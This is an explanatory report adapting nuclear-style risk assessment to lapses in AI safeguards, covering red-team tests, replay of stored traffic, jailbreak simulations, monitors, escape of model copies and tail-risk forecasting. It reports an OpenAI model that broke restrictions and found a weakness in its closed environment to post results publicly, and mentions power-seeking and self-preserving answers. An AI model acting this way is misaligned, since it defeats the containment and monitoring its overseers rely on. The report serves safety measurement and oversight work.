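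Multiplying this by the exposure time and the share of attempts reached gives the formula at the start. If the true attempt rate in the worked example were 100 a year instead of 10, the lapse would have added ten times as much risk, and testing the safeguard would not reveal the error.

An overseer can avoid this problem when comparing two lapses on the same route to harm, provided that neither changed how often people tried. Suppose a second lapse in the same year raised the chance of success by 0.1 percentage points for 10 days, but affected every attempt. Multiplying the increase in percentage points by the number of days and the share of attempts affected gives 0.4 × 30 × 0.2 = 2.4 for the original lapse and 0.1 × 10 × 1 = 1 for the second. The original therefore added 2.4 times as much risk, whatever the attempt rate and the harm. The overseer can use this ratio to decide which lapse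 to investigate first, but not to judge whether either was serious.

### Testing with a red team

The difference in success probability is the term a developer can investigate most directly by experiment. In the red-team test that Clymer and colleagues describe, experts write a representative set of harmful requests, and each tester tries to get as many of them answered as possible. The developer grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unprotected model's answer). For each tester, the developer plots the answers obtained against the time spent, then combines these curves into a single trend.

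When a tester does something that would normally lead to a ban, the developer tells them so and adds time to their score instead of banning them. Testers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time testing anything else. A different team finds out how much time an attacker loses to a ban.

The testers also need a reason to try hard. Clymer and colleagues suggest hiring contractors with a record of defeating safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, and making sure they own no shares in the developer. They also suggest opening the test to the public and paying for results. All testers should have at least the information and resources a real novice could get.

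A safety case needs this test only for the safeguards in use. To rate a lapse, the developer would run it twice, once with the safeguards set up as they were during the lapse and once with them repaired. Two teams of similar skill would be better than one team doing both tests, because a single team would carry what it learned in the first test into the second. Each team would need enough people to average out individual luck.

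Existing tests suggest that this could detect large differences. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of malicious request, defeating one model's safeguards took 40 times as much expert effort as defeating the other's. The institute has found weaknesses in every system it has examined. In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that the institute's red team had recently obtained hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours.

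Both results measure effort, not the probability of success. What takes an expert six hours might take a novice weeks, and someone with hacking tips still has to carry out a hack. A 40-fold drop in effort also doesn't mean a 40-fold rise in risk. If the invented safeguards became 40 times easier to get around, the time needed to do so would fall from 40 days to one, and the whole attempt would take 21 days instead of 60. Even if every novice persisted for all 21 days, the average chance of success would be 1%, ten times the figure with the safeguards intact. To convert effort into risk, the developer has to know how many people give up at each stage, which it can't learn from a red team paid to persist.

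The approach also works better for some harms than others. Clymer and colleagues think their argument is hard to make for harms that require only a few requests. Time is a weak barrier to these harms, since an attacker who gets past the safeguard once may already have everything they need.

### Replaying stored traffic and past incidents

If the developer kept the requests that users sent during the lapse, it can run them through the repaired safeguard and count how many are blocked. Unlike a red-team test, this uses real users' requests, so it could show how many apparent attempts at misuse the weakness affected. Staff would still have to separate serious attempts from curiosity, jokes and legitimate research.

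Replay is less good at showing how much the safeguard would have helped. Suppose the repaired filter stops 95 of 100 dangerous requests from the stored traffic. Some of the people whose requests were blocked would have reworded them and tried again, so we can't conclude that the filter would have prevented 95% of the harm. During the lapse they had no reason to retry, so the record doesn't contain their second attempts. A red team can supply that information, so the two tests would work best together.

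OpenAI has used replay to test safeguards against its own model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model that could work on a problem for very long periods and sometimes broke restrictions to finish. OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can halt the session. It then recreated a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity.

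This is fairly good evidence that the new safeguards were better, but it doesn't supply the numbers the formula needs. OpenAI did not say how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught. It noted that the model didn't necessarily attempt the same misaligned action each time, partly because of randomness and partly because the recreated environments were imperfect. The test also included only cases OpenAI already knew about, so it left out any incidents that the old safeguards missed and nobody has noticed since.

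There are better figures for the accuracy of replay in general. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing the old model's last reply and having a new model write one instead. OpenAI used this to predict how often the new model would show each of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour after release. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would typically come out as about 15 or 7. Some errors were much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports that the method predicted GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, 1.7 times per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction.

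Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the replay environment and the real one. They replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and compared the results with what it had actually done, so the environment was the main remaining difference. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the environment, the worst error would have been about a factor of 2.5. A developer testing a repaired safeguard could run a similar check by first replaying the traffic with the safeguard still degraded. If that replay didn't reproduce what happened during the lapse, the developer would have little reason to trust a replay with the repaired safeguard.

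The copy is especially hard to get right for agents, because the files they read, the web pages they search and the programs they run keep changing. In a test using records of OpenAI staff working with coding agents, a second model simulated the outside tools, and another system tried to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. When the second model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and a database of past tool responses, the simulated sessions fooled the other system 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without that access, the figure was 11.6%.

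Very rare behaviour is a bigger obstacle. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. In the worked example, ten attempts a year with 100 requests each would make 1,000 dangerous requests, or one in every million messages on a service that handled a billion a year. A developer with stored traffic could avoid this limit by running the repaired filter over every message instead of a sample, but even a very accurate filter would then flag far more innocent messages than dangerous ones.

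### Attackers look for the weak point

An attacker who learns that a safeguard is down may exploit it, whereas a broken generator doesn't make grid failures more common. Several terms in the formula then change at once. In the worked example, suppose that word of the weakness spreads, attempts double to 20 a year, and the share using the unprotected route rises from a fifth to half. The expected number of extra successes rises fivefold, from 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 3.3 × 10⁻³, although the fault is the same.

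Attempts also stop being independent, because one person who finds a way in can tell everyone else. A red-team test done before that happens would overestimate how long later attackers need. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testing to continue as long as a model is in use, with testers free to search for whatever real attackers might find or buy.

The NRC faces the same difficulty when a plant's guards, fences or searches fail, and it does not calculate a change in core damage frequency for these faults. The NRC's *Technical Basis for the Baseline Security Significance Determination Process* (2022) states that the probability that someone will attack a plant is "always unknown". When inspectors screen a fault, they instead judge how much it would help an attacker who tried to exploit it, rate that impact as low, medium or high, and then consider how long the fault lasted. According to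 the NRC, a 2025 draft revision of the guidance describes a tool that would also account for how likely an attacker is to notice the weakness.

Some of the NRC's reasoning applies directly to AI. The NRC generally treats a flaw in a security programme as easier to exploit than one person's mistake, because an attacker who watches the plant or has help from inside can discover the flaw and plan an attack that uses it, while a mistake is brief and hard to predict. An AI product that never had a filter is like the flawed programme, and a filter that crashes at random for a few minutes is like the mistake. Even if both left the same number of requests unfiltered over a year, the product without a filter would probably be more dangerous.

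The NRC also rates security lapses without considering whether anyone exploited them. If a plant leaves certain sensitive security documents unattended, the rating depends on what they contain, where they were left and for how long, not on whether an outsider read them. This is consistent with how the NRC rates broken pumps.

An AI overseer could copy this method and leave out the attempt rate. It could then rank lapses without having to defend a number that nobody knows. But it couldn't say whether a serious-looking lapse had added one chance in a thousand of a catastrophe or one in a billion, which matters if the overseer also has to decide how much a developer should spend on preventing the next lapse.

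### One fault can weaken several safeguards

Developers use several safeguards together so that one can catch what another misses. Multiplying their failure rates gives the share of dangerous requests that get past all of them, but only if the failures are unrelated. Suppose they are, and that refusal training lets 10% of dangerous requests through and a blocking classifier lets 5% through. Then 0.5% get past both. Switching off the classifier raises this to 10%, a twentyfold increase.

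The failures are probably related, because a request worded cleverly enough to get past one safeguard is more likely to get past another. Suppose that half of the requests that get past the refusal training also get past the classifier. Then 5% of requests get an answer with both safeguards working, and losing the classifier only doubles that to 10%. Treating the safeguards as independent would underestimate the share answered in normal use by a factor of ten. It would also overestimate the share added by losing the classifier, giving 9.5 percentage points instead of 5.

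The error goes the other way if one fault weakens several safeguards at once. Nuclear engineers know this kind of dependence well, since a pump in perfect condition can't run without electricity. In the system that Clymer and colleagues imagine, the classifiers block dangerous requests and record them. Those records lead to account bans and, in bad cases, reports to the police. The classifiers also identify successful new attacks, which the developer uses to retrain the model and the classifiers every 24 hours. If someone switched the classifiers off, the developer would still have procedures for bans and retraining but much less information to base them on. An analyst who changed only the classifiers' failure rate would therefore underestimate the added risk.

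The NRC can draw on a large record of shared failures when it adjusts its figures. According to the NRC, a review of its database found 341 common-cause failures between 1989 and 2021, about 10% of which affected similar equipment in different reactors. AI has no comparable record. Murray and colleagues consider reports of AI incidents too scarce for reliable statistics, so any figure for how often two AI safeguards fail together would rest largely on judgement.

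Developers have one advantage over plant operators, who can test a second generator only now and then. A developer may have logs that show whether a second filter ran on every request during the lapse. Such logs can't prove that the filter caught everything, but they can rule out the possibility that the same mistake switched it off too.

### When the model makes the attempt

Monitoring and containment are partly meant to stop the model's own misconduct, so the attempt rate has to include attempts that no user asked for. In one of the incidents that led OpenAI to pause its long-running model and add the new monitor, the company had told the model to post test results only to Slack. The benchmark's instructions were to post them on a public website, and the model did so after spending an hour finding a weakness in its closed environment. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task.

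The environment had contained less persistent models but failed to contain this one, so both the attempt rate and the chance of success rose although nobody had changed the safeguard. A nuclear analyst can treat a generator's failure rate as a property of the generator, but the failure rate of AI containment depends on the model inside, so a developer has to measure it again for each new model.

The attempt rate may be easier to estimate for AI agents than for human attackers, because every attempt happens on the developer's own computers. If the agents carry out a million tasks a year and try to get around a restriction in one task out of 10,000, the attempt rate is 100 a year. But the developer can count only the attempts it notices. If the degraded safeguard is the monitor, fewer attempts will be recorded while more succeed, and the developer would have to recheck the old sessions with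 a working monitor to get a usable count.

Comparing the risk with that in a world without AI makes little sense for this kind of harm. Murray and colleagues point out that scenarios in which people lose control of an AI have no ordinary baseline, since without AI there would be nothing to lose control of. This isn't a problem when estimating the risk added by a lapse, because the no-AI risk cancels out.

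A harder problem is that the attempts are closely related, because copies of one model are nearly identical, whereas criminals have different skills and ideas. Suppose each of a hundred copies tries once to escape, with a 1% chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. If instead there is a 1% chance that the model knows a method that works, and every copy would use it, the chance of any escape is only 1%, but all hundred copies would escape together. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, so the formula gives the same answer unless the analyst uses a higher harm figure for a mass escape.

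The model may also fail in a way the analyst never considered. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that this is why nuclear-style failure rates for individual components don't carry over to AI. They recommend placing likelihood and harm in broad bands, such as powers of ten, instead of estimating exact values. An overseer would then report the 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ in the worked example as between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, if the inputs were good enough to support even that range.

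## How long the safeguard was weak

In the formula for incremental risk, doubling the exposure time doubles the result. The end of a lapse is usually easy to date, because someone repairs the safeguard, but the beginning is harder. A backup generator may stand idle for a month between tests, and a failed test doesn't show which day the generator broke. AI safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing, so an overseer would need rules for estimating when a weakness began.

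### How the NRC dates a fault

The NRC measures the time from when the equipment last worked, in a test or in real use, until it failed or someone found the fault. The December 2025 edition of its analysts' handbook calls this period t. How much of t counts depends on what caused the fault.

All of t counts if the fault began when the equipment last ran. For example, a worker might leave a switch in the wrong position while shutting down a generator after a successful test, so that the generator could not have started on any day since. All of t also counts if nobody can identify the cause.

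If a thorough investigation rules out that the generator failed during its last run but can't establish when it did fail, it is counted as broken for half of t. Corrosion is a typical cause of such failures. If the generator was equally likely to break on any day in the period, it had on average been broken for half the period when someone found out.

The choice can change a finding's colour. At the invented plant described earlier, a broken generator raises the CDF by 6 × 10⁻⁵ per year. Suppose it fails a test 120 days after the last successful one:

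all of t: 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 120/365 = 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ per year, which is Yellow

half of t: 6 × 10⁻⁵ × 60/365 = 9.9 × 10⁻⁶ per year, which is White

An operator that can't explain the failure gets the worse rating. This gives operators a good reason to investigate properly, but also a reason to favour explanations that involve slow decay.

These figures leave out repair time, which the NRC normally adds in full. Repair time runs until the equipment has passed a test and is back in service. Adding just one day of repair would make the half-time figure in this example Yellow too.

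Repairs made up more than half of the exposure time in a case at the Waterford plant in Louisiana. According to the NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2025), a diesel generator failed a test on 11 December 2024, 21 days after it had passed one. Staff replaced several parts before they found the faulty relay, and the generator was out of service for 13 days. The NRC counted the 13 days of repair plus half of the 21 days, and estimated the added risk at 1.56 × 10⁻⁶ per year, a preliminary White finding. Counting all 21 days could at most have doubled that estimate, so the finding would have been White under either rule.

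The NRC also has a rule for one mistake that disables two pieces of equipment at overlapping times. The analyst divides the exposure into three segments, with only the first item broken, then both, then only the second, and adds up the risk from each. The same approach would suit an AI developer whose faulty update switched off a blocking classifier for days 1 to 40 and account bans for days 31 to 60. Suppose that losing the classifier raises attackers' chance of success by 0.4 percentage points, losing the bans raises it by 0.2, and losing both raises it by 1.5. Multiplying each increase by the number of days gives:

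(0.4 × 30) + (1.5 × 10) + (0.2 × 20) = 31

Treating the two faults separately would give only 22. The ten days of overlap are a sixth of the total time but account for almost half of the added risk.

The NRC's usual one-year cap applies even if the fault dates from the plant's construction, but managers can still consider the true duration as a qualitative factor when deciding the rating.

### Equipment that wears out in use

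Some faults develop only while a machine is running. In the NRC's models, a generator normally has to run for 24 hours in an accident, so the exposure time for this kind of fault begins when the generator could no longer have run that long, even if it would still have started.

In January 2008, a generator at the Cooper plant in Nebraska stopped less than a minute after starting because an electrical connector had come loose. The NRC's *Final Significance Determination for a White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2008) assumed that vibration had loosened the connector a little in each monthly test. By counting back through the tests, the analyst estimated how long the generator would have run if the plant had needed it earlier:

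| Period | Days | Estimated running time before failure |
|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 January 2008 | 2 | Under a minute, or none during repairs |
| 10 December to 14 January | 35 | 5.35 hours |
| 13 November to 10 December | 27 | 11.2 hours |
| 15 October to 13 November | 29 | 16.5 hours |
| 13 September to 15 October | 32 | 22.3 hours |

Counting all 125 days as a complete breakdown would have overstated the risk, because a generator that runs for 22 hours gives staff much longer to restore power from the grid than one that stops at once.

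The operator disputed the starting date, arguing that workers had probably disturbed a badly assembled connector during maintenance on 14 and 15 January and that the exposure had therefore lasted about two days rather than four months. The NRC thought this unlikely, because the work had been on the opposite side of the generator and the connector was hard to reach. It kept its dates and rated the finding White, at 3.1 × 10⁻⁶ per year.

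At the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina, nobody knew when a generator's fuel pipe had started to crack. The NRC counted back until it had covered 24 hours of the generator's running time, which gave an exposure period of 162 days.

### Dating an AI lapse

If a software change weakened a safeguard, the developer's records may show almost to the minute when it happened. One example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which also replies to posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's account, which dates the faulty update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025. The update accidentally added outdated instructions, including one that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people. Grok then ignored its core values in some replies and reinforced hate speech in the conversations it joined.

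The exposure time was 16 hours, from when the update went live until xAI temporarily disabled the chatbot on X. In another part of its account, reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), xAI explained that it had noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July and then tested the instructions to find the lines responsible. The 16 hours include the time between noticing the problem and disabling the chatbot, but not the later work on a permanent fix, because by then Grok wasn't replying to anyone. The NRC similarly leaves out time when a plant is shut down, unless its rules require the equipment to work during a shutdown.

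Without a record of the change, an overseer could fall back on the NRC's rules and start from the last time the safeguard worked. On a busy service, a filter might block a request only minutes before it fails, but that shows only that the filter was running. A weakened filter may still block crude requests while letting cleverly worded ones through. Only a proper red-team test can show that it worked as well as intended, so if the last test was six months ago, all six months are in doubt. The test also has to cover the right product, since testing the public chatbot won't reveal that a filter is missing from a separate service for business customers.

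The hardest safeguards to date are those that wear down as attackers learn. Each new trick makes a filter slightly less useful, and there may be no day on which it failed. The NRC's half-time rule doesn't fit this case, because the NRC reserves it for equipment that has stopped working altogether. Instead, the analyst could estimate how far the chance of success had risen on each day, and add up the days:

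total weakness = ∫ Δp(t) dt

Here Δp(t) is the rise in attackers' chance of success on day t. Suppose two red-team tests 90 days apart show a rise of 0.4 percentage points. If the chance rose steadily, the average rise was 0.2 points, which adds as much risk as 45 days at the full 0.4. If one trick published on day 10 caused the whole rise, the added risk is equivalent to 80 days at 0.4. The developer could narrow this range by finding out when the trick first appeared online, or by testing more often.

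A new version of the model can end a lapse, because retraining may teach it to refuse requests that got past the old version. A new version can also make a lapse more dangerous. If a more capable model is released through a route with no filter, attackers get better help from that day, and the analyst should start a new segment then. Sometimes a developer repairs a filter and then loses it again in the next release because nobody checks releases for missing filters. Under the NRC rule for repeated faults with one cause, the two periods without the filter would count together.

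Repairs would need a clear definition too. By the NRC's standard, an AI lapse would last until the repaired safeguard had passed a test in the live product, not just until an engineer had written the fix. The NRC allows an exception for repairs that need lengthy construction if the operator takes other precautions immediately, and gives the example of people watching for fires while a fire wall is rebuilt. An AI developer that needed three months to train a new classifier could have staff review suspicious conversations in the meantime. It would make more sense to count those months at a lower success probability than to leave them out, since the reviewers would miss some dangerous conversations.

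### When risk does not grow in proportion to time

The formula gives every day of a lapse the same weight. This is reasonable for a reactor, because the grid may fail on any day and an accident usually develops within hours. It is also reasonable for AI harms that take minutes, such as sending a fraudulent email or posting abuse. If a filter is off for twice as long, about twice as many of these attempts can get through.

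Assuming that risk grows in proportion to the length of the lapse works less well for an attack that takes weeks to prepare. Suppose attackers make no progress while a safeguard is intact and need 20 days once it fails. If the safeguard is down for only 10 days, nobody has time to finish. If it is down for 30 days, those who start in the first 10 can finish, and if it is down for 60 days, those who start in the first 40 can. Doubling the lapse from 30 days to 60 makes four times as many attacks possible.

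Attackers would probably make some progress even with the safeguard intact. Clymer and colleagues included this progress when they simulated a sudden failure of all of a model's safeguards. In their simulation, attempts start at random times. Each novice's chance of success grows slowly at first, because getting around the safeguards takes time. Then a "universal jailbreak" appears, a trick that gets any dangerous request answered.

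From that day on, the novices keep the progress they have made and advance as fast as they would with an unprotected model. For example, if a novice has spent 30 days making the progress that takes 10 days with an unprotected model, the simulation continues as though the novice had used an unprotected model for 10 days. Clymer and colleagues ran the simulation many times and combined the results.

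Before the jailbreak, the yearly risk had levelled off below the imaginary developer's limit. Afterwards it rose quickly, but took about three months to cross the limit, and later levelled off at a higher value. Clymer and colleagues concluded that fixing the safeguards or restricting access within one month would be soon enough.

The simulation rests on three assumptions:

- Once the safeguards fail, the model is as helpful to attackers as if it had never had any.
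- How fast a novice's chance of success grows depends only on what that chance already is and on the model in use.
- The jailbreak doesn't change how many people try or when they start.

The last of these is the most doubtful. If news of the jailbreak led to more attempts, the risk would cross the limit sooner. The published outline of the code also appears to count the progress made before the jailbreak twice, which would overstate the risk afterwards.

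The three months came from example parameters, and Clymer and colleagues describe their one-month response time as arbitrary, so the figure is not a forecast. The result also depends on how far the limit is above the normal risk, since even a small increase could cross a limit set just above it. Clymer and colleagues accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave such harms as an open question.

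For slow attacks, the simulation gives good reason to expect a delay between a safeguard's failure and the resulting harm. But a one-month lapse could still lead to harm. The simulation shows when successful attacks happen, and it doesn't include a repair. If the developer fixed the safeguards after a month, there might have been few extra attacks by then, but many novices would be closer to succeeding than they would have been without the lapse.

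### Harm that outlasts the repair

The invented novice from the previous section needs 100 answers, which take 60 days to get with the safeguards intact and 30 days with them degraded. Suppose the safeguards are degraded for 10 days in the middle of the attempt. The novice gets about 33 answers in that time instead of 17, so finishes on day 50 instead of day 60. Some people who would have given up between day 50 and day 60 now get all the answers they need, possibly weeks after the safeguards are repaired.

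Users can also save the answers they get during a lapse or pass them on, so the lapse may help people who only start planning an attack a year later. Bans and better filters can stop a user from getting more answers, but they don't remove copies that were already saved or shared.

If someone steals a model's weights, the added risk continues after the access controls are repaired, because the thief still has a copy. The risk fades mainly as models that anyone can download become equally capable and the stolen one no longer gives its holder an advantage. An hour-long gap in the protection of the weights could therefore add more risk than a year without a chat filter, if someone copied the weights during that hour.

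The formula for incremental risk needs another term to include these effects:

incremental risk = a × D × [s × Δp × T + ∫ k(v) dv]

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage per success, s is the share of attempts reached, Δp is the rise in the chance of success, and T is the exposure time in years. The integral covers attempts that begin after the repair, where v is the time since the repair and k(v) is how much higher the average chance of success still is for attempts that begin then. If attacks take a long time, the analyst also has to add the attempts that were already under way when the lapse began.

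If the lasting effect starts at k₀ and halves every h years, the integral comes to k₀ × h / ln 2, or about 1.44 × k₀ × h. In the earlier worked example, with 10 attempts a year, a 30-day lapse added 6.6 × 10⁻⁴ expected successes. Suppose that someone also posted the answers online, which raised the average chance of success by 0.02 percentage points at first, and that this effect halved every year. The extra term would be:

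10 × 0.0002 × 1.44 × 1 = 2.9 × 10⁻³

This is more than four times the risk from attempts made during the lapse. If the answers leaked on the first day, repairing the filter a week earlier would have made little difference.

The developer would usually have to guess the size of k₀, since it can't see who kept the answers or what they did with them. If stored conversations showed that no dangerous answers had gone out, there would be no leaked information to worry about, but this might not improve the developer's rating. An overseer that ignored good luck, as the NRC does, could count the leak that might have happened when it rated the developer, and use the stored conversations to decide what to do next.

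### Lapses longer than a year

The one-year cap makes sense for the NRC's annual average because a fault present all year already has its full effect on that average. A three-year fault doesn't raise the annual rate any more than a one-year fault, but it creates about three times the total chance of an accident.

An AI overseer that wanted to know the total added risk would have to drop the one-year cap. In the worked example, with the weakness reaching 20% of attempts, one year would add 0.008 expected successes and three years would add 0.024. The cap would leave out two thirds of that three-year total. The classifier gap that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 lasted eleven months, so the cap would not change the estimate for it.

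Even the annual rate can be misleading if the model changes during the lapse. If a missing filter goes unnoticed for three years while the developer releases several increasingly capable models, most of the added risk may come from the last year. Counting only the first year would give a low figure based on a model that nobody uses any more, so a capped estimate should at least use the worst twelve months.

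The cap also shouldn't apply to harm after the repair. If someone copies a model's weights during a one-hour gap, the exposure time is one hour, but the thief may still have a useful copy two years later.

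## How much use the weakness reached

A month-long failure of a blocking classifier is likely to matter more on a product with 100 million users than on one with 100 users. The formula for incremental risk accounts for this with the attempt rate and the share of attempts that the weakness reached. The NRC's calculation has no such share because it estimates the risk for one reactor at a time.

According to the NRC's *Regulatory Background on Multiunit Risk*, each US reactor has its own licence, and the agency's limits on acceptable risk apply to each reactor separately. The NRC first proposed limits for whole sites in the early 1980s. Some commenters objected that this would tighten requirements for reactors that shared a site, and the Commission that heads the agency agreed to change the proposal. After that, the NRC had little regulatory reason to estimate a site's total risk, although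 35 US sites had two or three working reactors when it wrote the paper.

Neighbouring reactors can still fail together. The NRC's *Results of Screening of Proposed Generic Issue Pre-GI-0001* describes scenarios at the Surry and Peach Bottom plants, with frequencies of around 10⁻⁶ per year, in which one event would damage the cores of both reactors. Suppose a flood big enough to damage both reactors at a site comes once in a million years. The risk model for each reactor gives a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁶ per year, and adding the two gives 2 × 10⁻⁶ damaged cores per year. The NRC accepts this sum as the site's risk from shared causes if the reactors are identical and the harm is proportional to the number damaged. The sum is the correct expected number of damaged cores, but it doesn't show that the same flood would damage both.

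When one mistake affects two reactors, analysts assess each reactor separately. In an example in the NRC handbook, the same deficiency endangers Unit 2 twice, first while it is running and again during a shutdown, when one of its cooling pumps is drawing power from Unit 1. The analyst adds the two risks and gives Unit 2 a single finding.

Copies of an AI model are much more alike than two reactors are, and they often share filters. One faulty update can remove a filter from every conversation on a product within minutes. An overseer that rated each copy separately would issue millions of findings for one mistake. It would make more sense to rate the lapse once and measure how much use it affected.

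### Choosing what to count

The best unit depends on how the harm happens.

| Unit | Harm it suits | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A single bad answer does the damage, such as a wrong medicine dose | One person may send thousands |
| Users | The harm builds up in one person over many conversations, such as dependence on a chatbot | Heavy and light users count equally |
| Accounts with dangerous intent | Planned misuse, such as a biological attack or hacking | One group may hold many accounts, and some go unnoticed |
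| Agent-hours | An agent breaks its restrictions while working | An hour in a sealed environment is less dangerous than an hour on the open internet |
| Whole models | Someone steals the weights, or training leaves a flaw in every copy | The count says little about how people use the model |

For planned misuse, the number of accounts with dangerous intent is the closest match to the attempt rate in the formula. The invented novice in the earlier example needs 100 answers, so an overseer who counted each request as an attempt would overstate the attempt rate a hundredfold. Accounts also need some grouping, because a count of banned accounts is less useful if one group has opened fifty of them. In its threat intelligence report, for example, Anthropic assigns cases to "Generative Threat Groups", its internal labels for actors it has observed abusing AI.

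Agent-hours measure use better than a count of tasks does, because a long task gives an agent more chances to do something wrong. They are still a rough measure, since some agents take more actions per hour than others. If weights are stolen, the developer's own traffic hardly matters because the thief's copy makes no requests on the developer's service. The number of models exposed and their capabilities are more informative.

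### The arithmetic of rare events

Where requests are the right unit, even a tiny failure rate can matter. If each of n requests independently has a probability p of going badly, the chance of at least one failure is:

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ 1 − e^(−np)

The expected number of failures is np. If one request in 100 million goes badly, the results are:

| Requests | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
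|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 million | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 10 | 99.995% |

The last two columns are easy to confuse. In a footnote, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that gets a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer. It approximates the chance of at least one harmful answer as np, the number of queries times the chance per query. This works when np is small, but here np is 1, which would make a harmful answer certain, when the actual chance is 63%.

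For a lapse on a large service, the expected number of failures is usually a better measure than the chance of at least one. Suppose a degraded filter raises the failure rate from 1 in 100 million requests to 5 in 100 million. Over 10 million requests, the chance of at least one failure rises from 9.5% to 39%. Over a billion requests, that chance was already 99.995% with the filter intact, so it can hardly rise, but the expected number of failures goes from 10 to 50.

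The same arithmetic limits what a developer can learn from testing. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance is about 10%. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100 million, a developer would need about 300 million tests without a single failure.

#### When the requests are not independent

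The formula still works when some requests are more dangerous than others, as long as they arrive independently from the same mixture. In that case, p can be the average over the mixture. The formula fails when one bad request makes others more likely, for instance when a trick that works once spreads to other users. Failures then come in batches, like the hundred copies of one model in the earlier example, which all escape together or not at all. Treating these failures as independent would overstate the chance of at least one failure and greatly understate how many would happen at once.

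The assumption also fails for users who keep asking, because a test that asks each question once is a poor guide to whether they will eventually get a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful questions to several fairly small models that anyone can download. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions when it always chose its most likely next word. When the researchers instead drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the questions.

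Rewording can matter even more. The researchers had another model rewrite the questions without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst of 25 rewrites. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports a similar pattern: when models almost always get a task right, their remaining failures are systematic and not spread evenly. An attacker who learns the pattern can send only requests that are likely to work.

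### Forecasting from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures in large deployments from much smaller tests. For each query, they measured the "elicitation probability", the chance that a random answer to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query can have a chance of 1 in 100,000 even if every answer the tester sees is safe, so a simple count of failures would miss that risk.

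The forecast uses the ten queries with the highest probabilities. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then fit a straight line to the scores:

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

Here ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n reaches, and a and b are constants. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst query in a much larger deployment. The fit uses this shape because extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large observations, predicts it for the tails of many distributions.

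As an invented example of what the line implies, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵. With ten times as many queries, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 5, a factor of 5/6. The method assumes that each further tenfold increase multiplies it by the same factor, giving about 4.2 for the worst query in 10,000 and 3.5 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would get a harmful answer about once in 3,000 tries.

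To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst query in sets of up to 90,000. With samples of 900 and sets of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the worst ones.

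They also forecast the chance that a whole deployment would produce at least one harmful answer. Since queries differ, the calculation uses a separate probability for each:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Forecasts based on 1,000 queries were wrong by roughly a factor of 20 on average for deployments of 10,000 to 500,000 queries. The total risk could be high even if no single query was likely to work.

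For most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute but misses other wordings of the same advice. In a smaller experiment, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telling keyword. The probabilities often followed the expected line there too. The method also forecast fairly accurately how often a model given different instructions would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions.

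A developer could make two forecasts for a lapse, one with the safeguard degraded and one with it intact. If the forecasts differed 1,000-fold, a 20-fold error would still leave a clear difference. The two success probabilities in the worked example differ only fivefold, so an error that large could hide the difference. Using the same queries for both forecasts might cancel some of the error, but Jones and colleagues did not test this.

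#### Better ways to measure small probabilities

Repeated sampling is expensive, and later researchers have found ways to reduce the cost. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its answers, and give each answer a weight:

weight = probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely as the original model to give a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The average of these values over all samples, counting safe answers as zero, estimates the original model's failure rate. This method could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. The results for 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded questions also predicted the worst cases among the other 70% with good accuracy. The method requires the model's weights, so an outside overseer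 would need the developer's help.

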